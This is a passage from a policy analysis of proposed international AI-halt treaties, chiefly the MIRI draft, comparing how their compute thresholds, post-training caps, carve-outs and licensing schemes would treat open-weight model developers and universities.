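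Lowering the ban to 10^22 would affect the hardware exemption more. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the present ban but only a week to reach the lower one. To keep the two-year margin, the CTB would have to cut the limit to about a sixth of one H100. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, counts as about a third of an H100 by the draft's measure, so the authorities would then have to monitor people's gaming computers.

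This problem is one of Scher and colleagues' main reasons for restricting research as well as training. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly concludes that governing AI through computation would probably fail once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Restricting research would burden far fewer people than monitoring consumer computers would. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop.

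They also fear sudden drops in the computation needed. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention of that size could arrive with little warning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes an uneven history, which makes this a stronger argument than the one from steady progress, because regulators could anticipate a steady threefold decline and adjust. Finally, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods, and no FLOP limit would cover it.

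Open developers could therefore keep training small models freely only if nearly everyone, including them, stopped looking for better ways to train general-purpose models. Even then, the exemption might not last. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue despite the restrictions, and the halt they propose could last decades. If leaks and unavoidable discoveries cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.5 a year, the hundredfold gap would close in a little over 11 years.

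Cheaper hardware could also shrink the exemptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the price of a cluster at the 16-chip limit would fall from $500,000 to about $135,000 in five years, and many more university departments and small firms would exceed the limit. The draft's limits on chip research would presumably slow the fall in prices.

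### Who can move the lines

Article III of the MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads the CTB, immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of an exempt cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, which at first requires the agreement of both the United States and China. The council also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can dismiss them.

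Either government could therefore end an emergency restriction after a month at the latest, which gives some protection to open developers whom Washington or Beijing wants to help. A laboratory in France or Canada would have less protection, because its government could send the council recommendations, raise a dispute and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote. Loosening a threshold would be harder than tightening it, because either power could veto the change and there is no emergency route to a higher limit. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength of the design.

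Article III doesn't limit the size of an emergency change or require notice to the people it affects. It also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed, or what would happen to training already under way. A laboratory might be two months into an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the ban threshold dropped to 5 × 10^23. Scher and colleagues already mention that the hardware limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, or one standard server. A research group that had bought two servers in good faith would then have to move at least one to a monitored facility.

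Some of the evidence for such changes would come from developers' own models. Article XIII allows the CTB to test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. Surprisingly good results from a small team's approved run might give the CTB a reason to lower the limits and forbid similar runs.

An exemption would be much easier to plan around if its number were written into the treaty and could be changed only by amendment. A university could buy hardware for the next five years and know what it would be allowed to train. But anyone with a better algorithm would also know exactly how much computation they could use without supervision. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a treaty that took three years to amend would be over 200 times too lenient by the time the amendment passed. In the MIRI draft, even a formal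 amendment needs only the consensus of the Executive Council, so writing the number into an article would protect small developers from changes by the Director-General but not by the two governments.

The draft doesn't consider some possible compromises. It could set a floor, perhaps at 10^20 FLOP, that officials could lower only with the consent of all member states. It could also allow developers to finish any run that was legal when it started. Either would reduce the safety margin somewhat, though much less than a permanent exemption at 10^22 FLOP would.

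Thresholds in national law face pressure to rise instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. As more developers cross a fixed threshold, regulators have more files to read and the rules burden more small firms, which gives governments a reason to raise it. Under a ban, governments would have a reason to lower the threshold as small models became more powerful.

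### Compute as a stand-in for danger

If the meaning of 10^24 FLOP changes several-fold every year, a treaty's reliance on it is questionable. Sara Hooker wrote in 2024, before any of the newer estimates, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), and she concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted.

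Newer models can outperform older ones that took far more computation to train. Scher compared two open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the computation used for Qwen2.5-72B, and did better on tests. Some of its lead comes from writing out much longer reasoning before it answers. The MIRI draft would have banned the older, weaker model and allowed the newer one with approval. Efficiency can differ as much between companies at the same time. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart with similar scores, although Claude apparently needed around a tenth of the computation.

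Computation used after training also complicates the thresholds, because a model can do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 when it can use far more computation to answer. It points out that no existing threshold law places a duty on the answering stage. However, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computation while answering, because the gains level off until researchers find better methods. Fine-tuning is another gap in these laws, since it usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training.

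Scher and colleagues concede most of this and defend computation only as "an available proxy", since nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Their defence works better against the evidence on distillation, long reasoning and cheap fine-tuning. These make small training runs more dangerous than their FLOP suggests, so they are reasons for a lower threshold, if there is to be one. The comparison of Grok and Claude is a bigger problem for the drafters, because it means that a wasteful developer can cross the threshold with a model no more dangerous than an efficient competitor's. Their only answer is that they prefer to err on the side of covering too many models.

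Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defend computation as an easy first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, supplemented by capability tests. Their argument supports the draft's approval band much more than its ban. When a filter wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer loses time on tests and paperwork, but above 10^24 FLOP the developer loses the model unless the CTB grants an exception. An open-source critic could therefore accept their whole argument and still oppose the MIRI draft's upper threshold.

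The drafters answer that a model can't be tested until it is trained, and a sufficiently dangerous model is a threat as soon as it exists. If that is right, a filter followed by tests comes too late for the largest training runs, however well it works for smaller ones. The disagreement is then about whether inspectors could notice danger partway through a large run and stop it in time. The draft relies on them to do this only up to 10^24 FLOP.

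Heim and Koessler also recommend more work on "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for the efficiency of the algorithms. If a limit were set in effective compute, its equivalent in ordinary FLOP would fall automatically, on a schedule that developers could see in advance, and the Director-General would have less need for emergency powers. Negotiators would first have to agree on how fast algorithms improve, and current estimates range from no improvement to sixtyfold a year.

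## Models already released and the right to modify them

The drafts' thresholds mostly govern future training. But dozens of models above the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold already exist, and anyone can download some of them. Negotiators would have to decide whether people may keep using these models, how much they may modify them, and whether developers may publish new ones.

### Why nobody can recall a model

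A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off its own servers, but if it withdraws an open model, it can delete only its own copy of the file. Everyone who downloaded the file can still run it without an internet connection and pass it on. A developer who publishes weights therefore gives up nearly every technical means of control, according to *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The developer cannot revoke a download, limit how much someone uses the model on their own hardware, or restore safeguards that a user has removed through training.

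People also change their copies. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes how users fine-tune open models on text from languages and cultures missing from the original training data. Users also quantise models (store each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller machine), prune them (delete some of the weights) and merge several into one, all without new data. A quantised or merged copy is a different file from the original, so an inspector searching for exact copies would miss it.

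A government could still order the big hosting sites to delete a model and forbid companies to build products on it. That would deter most businesses but would hardly affect a criminal who already has the file. Scher and colleagues do not propose this. They write that nobody could feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but that governments could feasibly prevent large modifications to them. The MIRI draft would therefore let people keep running existing open models but limit how much further they could train them.

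This tolerance depends on how capable the models are when the agreement starts. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They write that if running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. For a model with public weights, those measures might come too late. The longer governments wait to sign, the harder it becomes to justify leaving every released model alone. An announced starting date would also give developers a reason to publish their strongest open models just before it.

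### The cap on post-training

The MIRI draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for other training. The lower limit makes sense because an existing model already has the abilities from its first training, and further training adds to them. Post-training runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP need the same approval as any other run of that size. The earlier text on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same cap.

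The draft defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and any training of an AI that existed before the agreement took effect. The second part would cover some cases the drafters may not have had in mind. For example, a student who continued training one of the partly trained copies of OLMo 2 that Ai2 has published would be doing pre-training in the ordinary sense but post-training under the draft. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the cap would allow 520 billion more tokens, a tenth of what training a new model of that size could use.

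The first part of the definition leaves unclear whether the cap covers new models. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that the cap is meant for AIs created before the agreement, but Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the limit. Read literally, the ban would also apply to a developer who had just pre-trained a new model with the CTB's approval. Many developers follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which reasons at length before answering. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, R1 took about 10^24 FLOP more than V3, ten times the cap. The estimates are rounded, so the real difference may be much smaller, but even a fifth of that amount would exceed the cap.

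The cap applies to closed models too, though their owners would often be starting from a stronger model.

### A worked example

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much fine-tuning the cap would allow. Assume that each token passes through 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters. At six operations per active parameter, training on one token takes 6 × 5.1 billion, or about 3.06 × 10^10 FLOP. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the number of tokens that would reach it:

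- The Monitored Threshold: 10^22 / (3.06 × 10^10) = about 330 billion tokens
- The post-training ban: 10^23 / (3.06 × 10^10) = about 3.3 trillion tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning is far below both limits. Suppose a hospital trains the model three times on 100,000 medical notes of 1,000 tokens each. That is 300 million tokens, or about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. The hospital could do this 1,000 times without having to report anything, even if the CTB counted all the repetitions as one run.

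The allowance covers fewer tokens for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Someone fine-tuning a dense model with 70 billion parameters would reach the ban after about 240 billion tokens, a fourteenth of the figure for gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning would also use up the allowance faster if the CTB counted the computation used to generate the model's attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, which would raise the total from six to eight and cut the limit for gpt-oss-120b to about 2.5 trillion tokens. Developers who discard many attempts would reach the limit sooner.

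Enforcing the post-training ban would be harder than enforcing the main one. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the main ban's threshold, but only about 73 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Its owner could therefore break the post-training ban without anyone seeing the run. They might still attract attention if they published the result and it was much better than the original. But the drafters' claim that governments could prevent large modifications is more convincing for data centres than for clusters of this size.

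The cap would also do little to prevent misuse. NTIA notes that malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and a job the size of the hospital's, or much smaller, may be enough. The MIRI draft targets superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues worry more about large gains in general ability. They fear new methods that make far better use of fine-tuning computation. If someone published such a method, people could apply it to every open model already in circulation, and no government could recall those models.

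### Fine-tuning on rented chips

Many people who fine-tune open models rent chips from a cloud company. Under the draft, large clusters would be in monitored facilities, where Article VII lets the CTB limit how fast chips exchange data. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. Slow connections would therefore let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones.

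They would also hinder legal fine-tuning. A job that fits on one chip would be unaffected, but one that needs a dozen chips working closely together might become impossibly slow, even if it is far below the Monitored Threshold. The CTB could solve this by leaving some machines unrestricted and checking what customers do on them. Without this, people who own a small cluster would have more freedom to modify models than people who rent the same chips by the hour, which would put poorer laboratories at a disadvantage.

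### Several people training the same model

The draft does not say how to add up successive runs. This matters most for fine-tuning, because different people often fine-tune the same model. The post-training threshold limits "runs", so the natural reading is that each run counts separately. A hundred successive runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP would then be legal and unreported, although they total nearly 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the ban threshold.

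Merging models could do something similar in less time. Ten people could each fine-tune their own copy of a model for a week on an exempt cluster, staying just under 10^22 FLOP, and then average the ten sets of weights. The merged model would have some of the benefit of nearly 10^23 FLOP of training, though probably less than one long run would give. Averaging takes very little computation and is hard to call training, since nothing learns from data. Article VIII restricts training methods designed specifically to evade the thresholds, so the CTB could object to a planned relay. It would have more trouble objecting when strangers build on each other's models, as already happens in much open development.

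If the CTB counted all the training a model had ever received, each new user would inherit a smaller allowance, and a popular open model might have none left after a few years. The CTB could instead add up only the runs that one person or organisation carries out on a model, perhaps over a year. A group could still evade the limit by taking turns, but a single developer could not split a banned run into legal pieces, and ordinary users would not have to research a model's history.

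### Publishing new weights

The MIRI draft has no rule on releasing weights. The CTB can pause training runs and test finished models, but these powers do not allow it to keep a legally trained model off the internet.

The draft has no release rule for new models trained within the cap, but these would rarely be much stronger than open models already in circulation. Mishcon de Reya cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute which suggests that risk depends on how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous capabilities, and not simply on whether its weights are open. By that standard, most new open models during a halt would add little risk. The exceptions would be models that are unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing viruses, and the draft has no release rule for those either.

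A bigger gap concerns closed models that companies trained before the agreement. Nothing in Article IV would stop a company from publishing the weights of such a model the day after the agreement took effect, even if its training had used a hundred times the Strict Threshold. Anyone could then legally post-train that model with up to 10^23 FLOP. A leak of stolen weights would have the same effect.

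Governments would presumably try to prevent such a release under Article I, which forbids them to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". But they could apply the same words to an approved open model if they came to see it as a threat. Article II also lets the CTB elaborate the list of dangerous AI activities while the agreement is in force. So although the agreement has no rule against open developers, it would not protect them from later restrictions.

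The coalition might find other reasons to restrict publication. Scher and colleagues suggest that states outside the agreement could be barred from using members' AI models over the internet, but such a ban would have no effect on a model anyone can download. They also want a state that withdraws to be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds. Inspectors could remove its large clusters, but they could hardly certify that nobody in the country still had gpt-oss-120b, which takes up about 60 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a single H100.

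The paper's only explicit recommendation on open weights, in an appendix of preparatory steps, is that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and evaluations, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the staged plan that follows, the two countries would also notify each other before major deployments above agreed thresholds. That would probably include large open releases, though having to notify the other country would not mean needing its permission.

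Miotti's 2023 treaty is much stricter. Its ban on possession and use makes no exception for existing models, so people would have to delete legally downloaded copies of models above the Moratorium Threshold, and companies would have to stop offering closed ones. Miotti expects the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction could make more existing models illegal to possess. A model published at 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful, subject to safeguards, until the parties lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^23, when every copy would become illegal. Under the MIRI draft, lowering a threshold would affect future training but not published models.

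PauseAI (2024) would allow deployment only "after no dangerous capabilities are present", with an international agency giving approval after evaluations. The proposal does not mention open weights, but publishing a model is surely a way of deploying it. The rule has no minimum size, so even small models might need testing before release. The agency would also have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. If fine-tuning counts as a new training run, someone adapting a seven-billion-parameter model in an evening would need international approval. Under the MIRI draft, the same person could train on 240 billion tokens before having to notify anyone.

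Testing before release is harder for open models than for closed ones because testers have to consider what a model could do after strangers fine-tune it, including with methods not yet invented. PauseAI expects its list of dangerous capabilities to change over time, but the agency could not take back an open model that had passed an earlier version of the test. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A regulator would therefore have to refuse every open release or accept that some approvals would be mistakes nobody could undo.

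PauseAI also wants to hold model creators liable for crimes that people commit with their models. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for criminal use and close accounts, but a developer who has published weights can do neither. This liability might discourage open releases even when the agency had approved them.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, an order to pause development would work while the developer had the only copy of the model. Once the model was published, the order would bind the original developer but not the thousands of people who could continue the work, so audits would have to come before release to be of much use.

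A treaty could include a narrower release rule. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which a developer gives access to gradually larger groups while evaluating the effects. Staged release lets the developer stop before the final stage, when the weights become public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context in which people will use the model, and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. Adding a rule like this to the MIRI draft might delay only a few specialised models, but open developers would probably oppose it because it would give the CTB its first explicit power over publication.

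### What open users would keep and lose

The MIRI draft largely meets the independence objection. A hospital that had downloaded a model could run it for decades. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so even very large open models could run on exempt hardware. The hospital could also fine-tune its model far more than it is likely to need.

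Its independence would depend on keeping its chips working and, if it needed more than 16, on the CTB. Article VII would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips in monitored facilities if it could not verify compliance. The CTB could also require chips to stay switched off when its checks were inadequate. An organisation with a large cluster might no longer depend on its vendor, but two governments could turn off its hardware. Miotti's treaty would give it even less independence, because it could not legally keep the strongest models.

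The MIRI draft only partly meets the objection about research access. Scientists could keep doing nearly everything they now do with the weights of existing models. A halt might even make some of this work easier, since researchers would have years to study one generation of models before the next arrived. But the draft does not require companies to share the weights of their closed models, so outside researchers could study the weights of only the second-best models during the halt.

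Users could still update existing open models by fine-tuning them on recent news, new programming languages or changes in medical guidelines, which requires far less text than 3.3 trillion tokens. They would mainly lose the improvements they now expect from each new generation of open models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, open models have been catching up with closed ones in capability within a few months. A halt would largely freeze whatever gap remained when it began.

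The halt would most hurt people whose language or profession the existing models serve badly. Fine-tuning can teach a model a lot about Welsh, but it may not make the model reason well enough to be trusted with a legal case. If no existing open model were good enough, these people would have to wait for the halt to end, use a closed model, or hope that a company published one of its older closed models. The company would lose little by publishing one, and open users would gain more than they would from any change to the small-run exemptions. The drafters would probably resist this, because it would also give everyone a stronger model to build on.

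## Licences, tiers and special permissions

During a halt, developers would need permission to train new open models larger than the exempt ones. The MIRI draft would have officials approve each run, while ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute would rely more on licences and proof of safety. The differences can be seen in the case of a hypothetical university group that wants to train a language model with 13 billion parameters on 6.4 trillion tokens, then publish the weights, code and data. By the usual formula, training would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. It would cost about $500,000 at MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP.

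### An application in the MIRI draft's middle band

The group would first need chips in a monitored facility. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s would need about a year for the run, while 256 would take just over three weeks.

Besides the code, the data and the estimate of computation that Article IV requires, the CTB can ask for any other document about the run. Its staff may look at the data only under supervision, at the data centre or through a secure channel, and a log records their access. If they do not get enough access, they can refuse the run. The university's text would fill about 25 terabytes, so the staff would presumably scan it with software and read samples.

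Inspectors then check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of approved techniques. The draft defines techniques broadly, to include network design, the optimiser (the rule for how far to shift each weight), the tokeniser (which cuts text into pieces), the way chips share the work, and the methods for generating and curating data. A group that wrote a better filter for web pages would therefore need to have it listed. The CTB can change the list unless the United States or China vetoes the change, but the draft has no procedure for developers to propose additions.

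The whitelist would probably hinder a university more than the paperwork would. Academics often train a model of this size to find out whether a new idea works. Under the MIRI draft, they could use listed methods at 5 × 10^23 FLOP and publish everything, which would still satisfy people who want to use or study a good open model. They could test new methods only in runs at most a fiftieth of that size, and only where the separate research limits allowed it. A new algorithm in the code could also get them into trouble, since Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence of forbidden research.

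The American and Chinese inspectors then decide whether to give written approval, and either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline and does not limit the reasons for refusal. Article VII provides for continuous verification at declared clusters, possibly by inspectors on site, so the visit may be less of a burden for a large data centre, while a small university facility might have to wait for inspectors to travel.

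When long training runs crash, engineers change settings to rescue them, so the draft has the CTB approve a set of small modifications in advance. The group has to report only the ones it makes. Replacing the optimiser halfway through would presumably need new approval.

The CTB can request copies of the model, called checkpoints, including the finished one. If a checkpoint looks worrying, an order to pause can cover a whole class of training runs, so the university could lose months because another group's similarly trained model did something alarming.

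A company would worry about checkpoints more than the university would, since the university plans to publish its model anyway. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility, and Article XIII provides that states will not get models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, and does not expressly exclude checkpoints.

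If an inspector refused, the group could not appeal. Article XI lets member states raise concerns about the agreement's implementation and ask the Executive Council to help settle them, so the group would have to persuade its government to complain. The country whose inspector refused would sit on the council and could block any decision. Starting without the signatures would be worse, because under Article II anyone who breaks the Article IV limits without the CTB's authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would apply to a doctoral student as well as to a secret state project.

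### Exemptions for particular activities

Paragraph 4 of Article IV lets the CTB authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the Director-General considers safe. Either the United States or China can veto a carve-out.

A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under CTB oversight, and is the draft's only exception to the ban. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a carve-out can give a presumption of approval. Article VI uses the same phrase for sales of AI chips between member states. In export control, it means that officials should approve a request unless they have a reason not to. Article IV does not specify whether both inspectors would still have to sign.

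Exemptions suit narrow systems best. A car company's driving model learns mostly from video and other sensor data, and would be hard to turn into a general assistant. Medical systems are harder to separate from general models. A system that reads scans is narrow, but one that reads a patient's notes and discusses them with a doctor usually starts as a general language model and is then trained on medicine. If the Director-General exempted the whole training run, the result might be a general model trained above the cap. If the exemption covered only narrow systems, it would leave out a large part of what hospitals want from AI.

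In its brief for American policymakers, ControlAI warns of the same loophole in national licensing, where an unscrupulous company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. The MIRI draft has a partial defence, because the CTB would oversee any training run exempted from the ban and could examine the result. Open language models are hard to exempt even when their developers are honest, because people can adapt them to almost anything, which is also why people value them.

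The exemptions have no rule on publishing model weights. A developer could apparently publish a medical model trained with 10^25 FLOP under an exemption, and anyone could then adapt it for other purposes with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. A careful Director-General would probably allow such a run only if the developer kept the weights private, so the exemptions would mostly help companies with closed models.

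Paragraph 4 also conflicts with the lower limit on post-training. If several hospitals trained gpt-oss-120b on medical data with another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would exceed that limit threefold, so paragraph 1 would ban the run. But paragraph 4 allows a presumption of approval for exempt runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would include this one. The drafters presumably want carve-outs to apply to the post-training ban too, but the text needs to make that explicit, since open users would mostly be modifying existing models.

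Academic safety researchers would benefit most from the exemption for safety evaluations. To find out what an open model could do in the wrong hands, they often have to train it to be more dangerous. Most of this work would fit in the free band, but a long reinforcement learning run on a large model might not. The exemption would spare researchers from having to justify each run separately.

### The tiers in Keep the Future Human

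In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts AI systems by their strength in three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks, or take actions that matter in the real world, with little human oversight. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not trained for. Intelligence is the ability to match human experts at what the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. GPT-4 is strong only in generality, a self-driving car only in autonomy, and AlphaFold only in intelligence, so all three belong in tier RT-1.

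| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the national authority | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus technical controls |
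| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | Ban | Ban |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The developer has to make the case, and the authority decides whether to accept it. In an explainer, the Future of Life Institute (2025) defends this requirement by comparison with other industries, where companies have to show that their products are safe, from medicines to sandwiches. It adds that products with more potential for harm should meet a higher standard, so a nuclear reactor should meet a higher one than a sandwich.

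The university's model would be general, so it would start in RT-1. The group could train it by any method without telling anyone, which is far more freedom than the MIRI draft would allow. But the tier depends on what the model can do, so the group might not be certain of the tier until training had finished. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because it is very general and can answer doctoral-level science questions. As training methods improve, a 13-billion-parameter model could reach that standard too.

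Open weights also make a higher tier more likely. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform long tasks, even if it does not do so by default. Anyone can connect an open model to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. The authority would therefore have to judge the university's model with these additions and its safeguards removed.

If a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, *Keep the Future Human* adds the computation that trained the other model to the total, unless a person has significantly changed the material in between. Suppose the university generated part of its training text with DeepSeek-V3. Its total would rise from 5 × 10^23 to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 at which reporting starts. If the model that generated the text had been trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the university would have to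 report a run costing half a million dollars as if it had cost tens of millions. The MIRI draft counts only the group's own training, though its inspectors would check the method of generating the text against the whitelist. *Keep the Future Human* is more lenient about failed experiments, and does not count trial models that people look at and discard.

Separately from the tiers, Aguirre explains how developers can claim exemptions from strict liability, which he calls safe harbours. One is for models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second in use. To claim it, a developer only has to give credible estimates of both figures. The university knows its training compute but cannot control how fast others will run the model, though it could reasonably argue that few organisations would use 10,000 H100s to run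 a model this small.

The other safe harbours, including one for systems with negligible expected harm, require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. Passive systems have to remain largely unable to act for themselves "even under modest modification", which few developers of general open models could guarantee. Aguirre expects these safe harbours to turn into lighter regulation once a regulator exists, so the compute threshold is the most valuable safe harbour for an open developer.

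### ControlAI's licences

*A Narrow Path* proposes national regulators that would be independent of politicians, run a licensing system, and allow deployment only after the developer had made a valid safety case. ControlAI develops this in its briefs, including a version for any country that would turn government AI safety institutes into independent regulators. These would license developers of models above certain compute thresholds and general-intelligence benchmarks. The regulator would have to be satisfied that a model was safe before, during and after its development, and some abilities, such as copying itself without permission, would be illegal.

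Using both triggers could catch an efficient developer that a compute threshold alone would miss. But a benchmark score, like Aguirre's tiers, is available only after at least some training, so a university might start a run that needed no licence and finish with a model that needed one.

The American brief adds licences for applications, which would also ensure that modified versions of an approved model still met the rules, especially if the changes made the model more capable. This is fairly simple for a closed model, because the company that holds the weights makes the changes. But thousands of people may change an open model, and most of them have never dealt with a regulator.

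ControlAI proposes a fast track that could help. A regulator would automatically approve a new application that was substantially similar to an existing licence and involved no significant increase in capability, although the applicant would still need any sector-specific approvals, such as those for medicine. If the university's model had a licence, a clinic that fine-tuned it on patient letters might get its own with little effort. The clinic would still have to apply, and someone would have to judge whether its version was more capable. A hobbyist who publishes a new variant every weekend would find even automatic approval tiresome and would probably not apply.

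### What an open release can satisfy

The table lists the main requirements that the university's project could face under these systems, including those that would apply only if its model reached a higher tier.

| Requirement | Proposal | Can the university meet it and publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and FLOP estimate | MIRI draft | Yes, and it publishes the code and data anyway |
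| Two inspectors' approval | MIRI draft | Possibly; it has no control over the decision |
| Listed techniques only | MIRI draft | Yes, if it gives up new methods |
| Checkpoints on request | MIRI draft | Yes |
| Registration | *Keep the Future Human*, RT-2 | Yes |
| Audits with access to the model's internals | *Keep the Future Human*, RT-2 | Yes, and outsiders can repeat them |
| Safety case for use of the model | *Keep the Future Human*, RT-2 | Perhaps; it has to cover other people's modifications |
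| Approval wherever people can use the model | *Keep the Future Human*, RT-2 | Hardly, unless countries recognise each other's approvals |
| Killswitch that nobody can remove | *Keep the Future Human*, RT-3 | No |
| Compliance after modification | ControlAI | Only for its own versions |

Requirements about training are fairly easy for an open developer to meet, and in some cases easier than for a company. Requirements about what happens to the model after training are harder to meet, because they assume that one organisation operates the model and can change it, monitor it or turn it off.

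National approval is harder to obtain for open models than for closed ones. RT-2 calls for a safety case and audits approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model. A company with a closed model can block customers in countries that have not approved it. Anyone can download an open model anywhere, so the university would need every authority's approval, and one refusal could stop the release. Aguirre suggests that international bodies could harmonise standards and perhaps review safety cases. A single international review would at least let open developers apply only once.

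The safety case also has to show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. That standard is absolute, so pointing out that people can already download DeepSeek-V3, which took six times as much computation, might not help the university. A regulator could conclude that a weaker model was too dangerous to publish while thousands of copies of a stronger one remained in circulation. The university would have a good case under a standard based on marginal risk.

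The killswitch requirement conflicts most clearly with open release. Aguirre's RT-3 requires a killswitch that nobody can remove, along with controllability and resistance to malicious use. Anyone who has the weights and can modify them can remove any off switch in the software. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they ran only on chips with a remote lock, but people could then run the model without being able to modify it freely, so it would no longer be open-weight. RT-3 therefore effectively bans open release, although the table of tiers does not describe it as a ban. Aguirre would probably consider that correct for a system strong in all three properties.

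### Licences for universities

The MIRI draft has no academic licence. Its rules depend on how much computation a run uses, which techniques it involves and, for carve-outs, what the system is for. Aguirre's tiers depend on the system, not on who builds it. He supports development by public bodies and nonprofits, citing Mozilla's role in web browsers, but wants strong safety constraints on them too. Scholefield and colleagues refuse to exempt even an international laboratory, so special treatment for universities would fit badly with their treaty.

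There are sensible reasons for not giving universities a special status. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and university networks are often easier to break into than company networks. If universities had a special status, a firm that could not get its own licence might also pay a university laboratory to train the model it wanted.

Open release makes that problem worse. Academic discounts on software usually forbid commercial use, but once a university publishes its weights, it cannot easily stop the sponsoring company from downloading them. An academic licence would therefore have to set conditions on the training run. A treaty could, for example, offer faster approval to any group that used listed techniques, published its data and stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Companies could also meet these terms, but they would have to make their data and methods public,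 which few would want to do.

The MIRI draft may already allow something like this. The Director-General can authorise carve-outs for other activities deemed safe, with a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. Replicating published models, or training open models for teaching, could qualify. This would require the Director-General's agreement and no veto from either power, but no amendment to the treaty. The same officials could withdraw the carve-out just as easily, so a university could hardly plan a five-year programme around it.

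### Whom licensing favours

Critics complain that licensing favours large firms. Supporters usually reply that licences apply only to expensive training runs, and that anyone who can pay for the computing can afford the paperwork. The strength of this reply depends on the threshold at which licensing starts.

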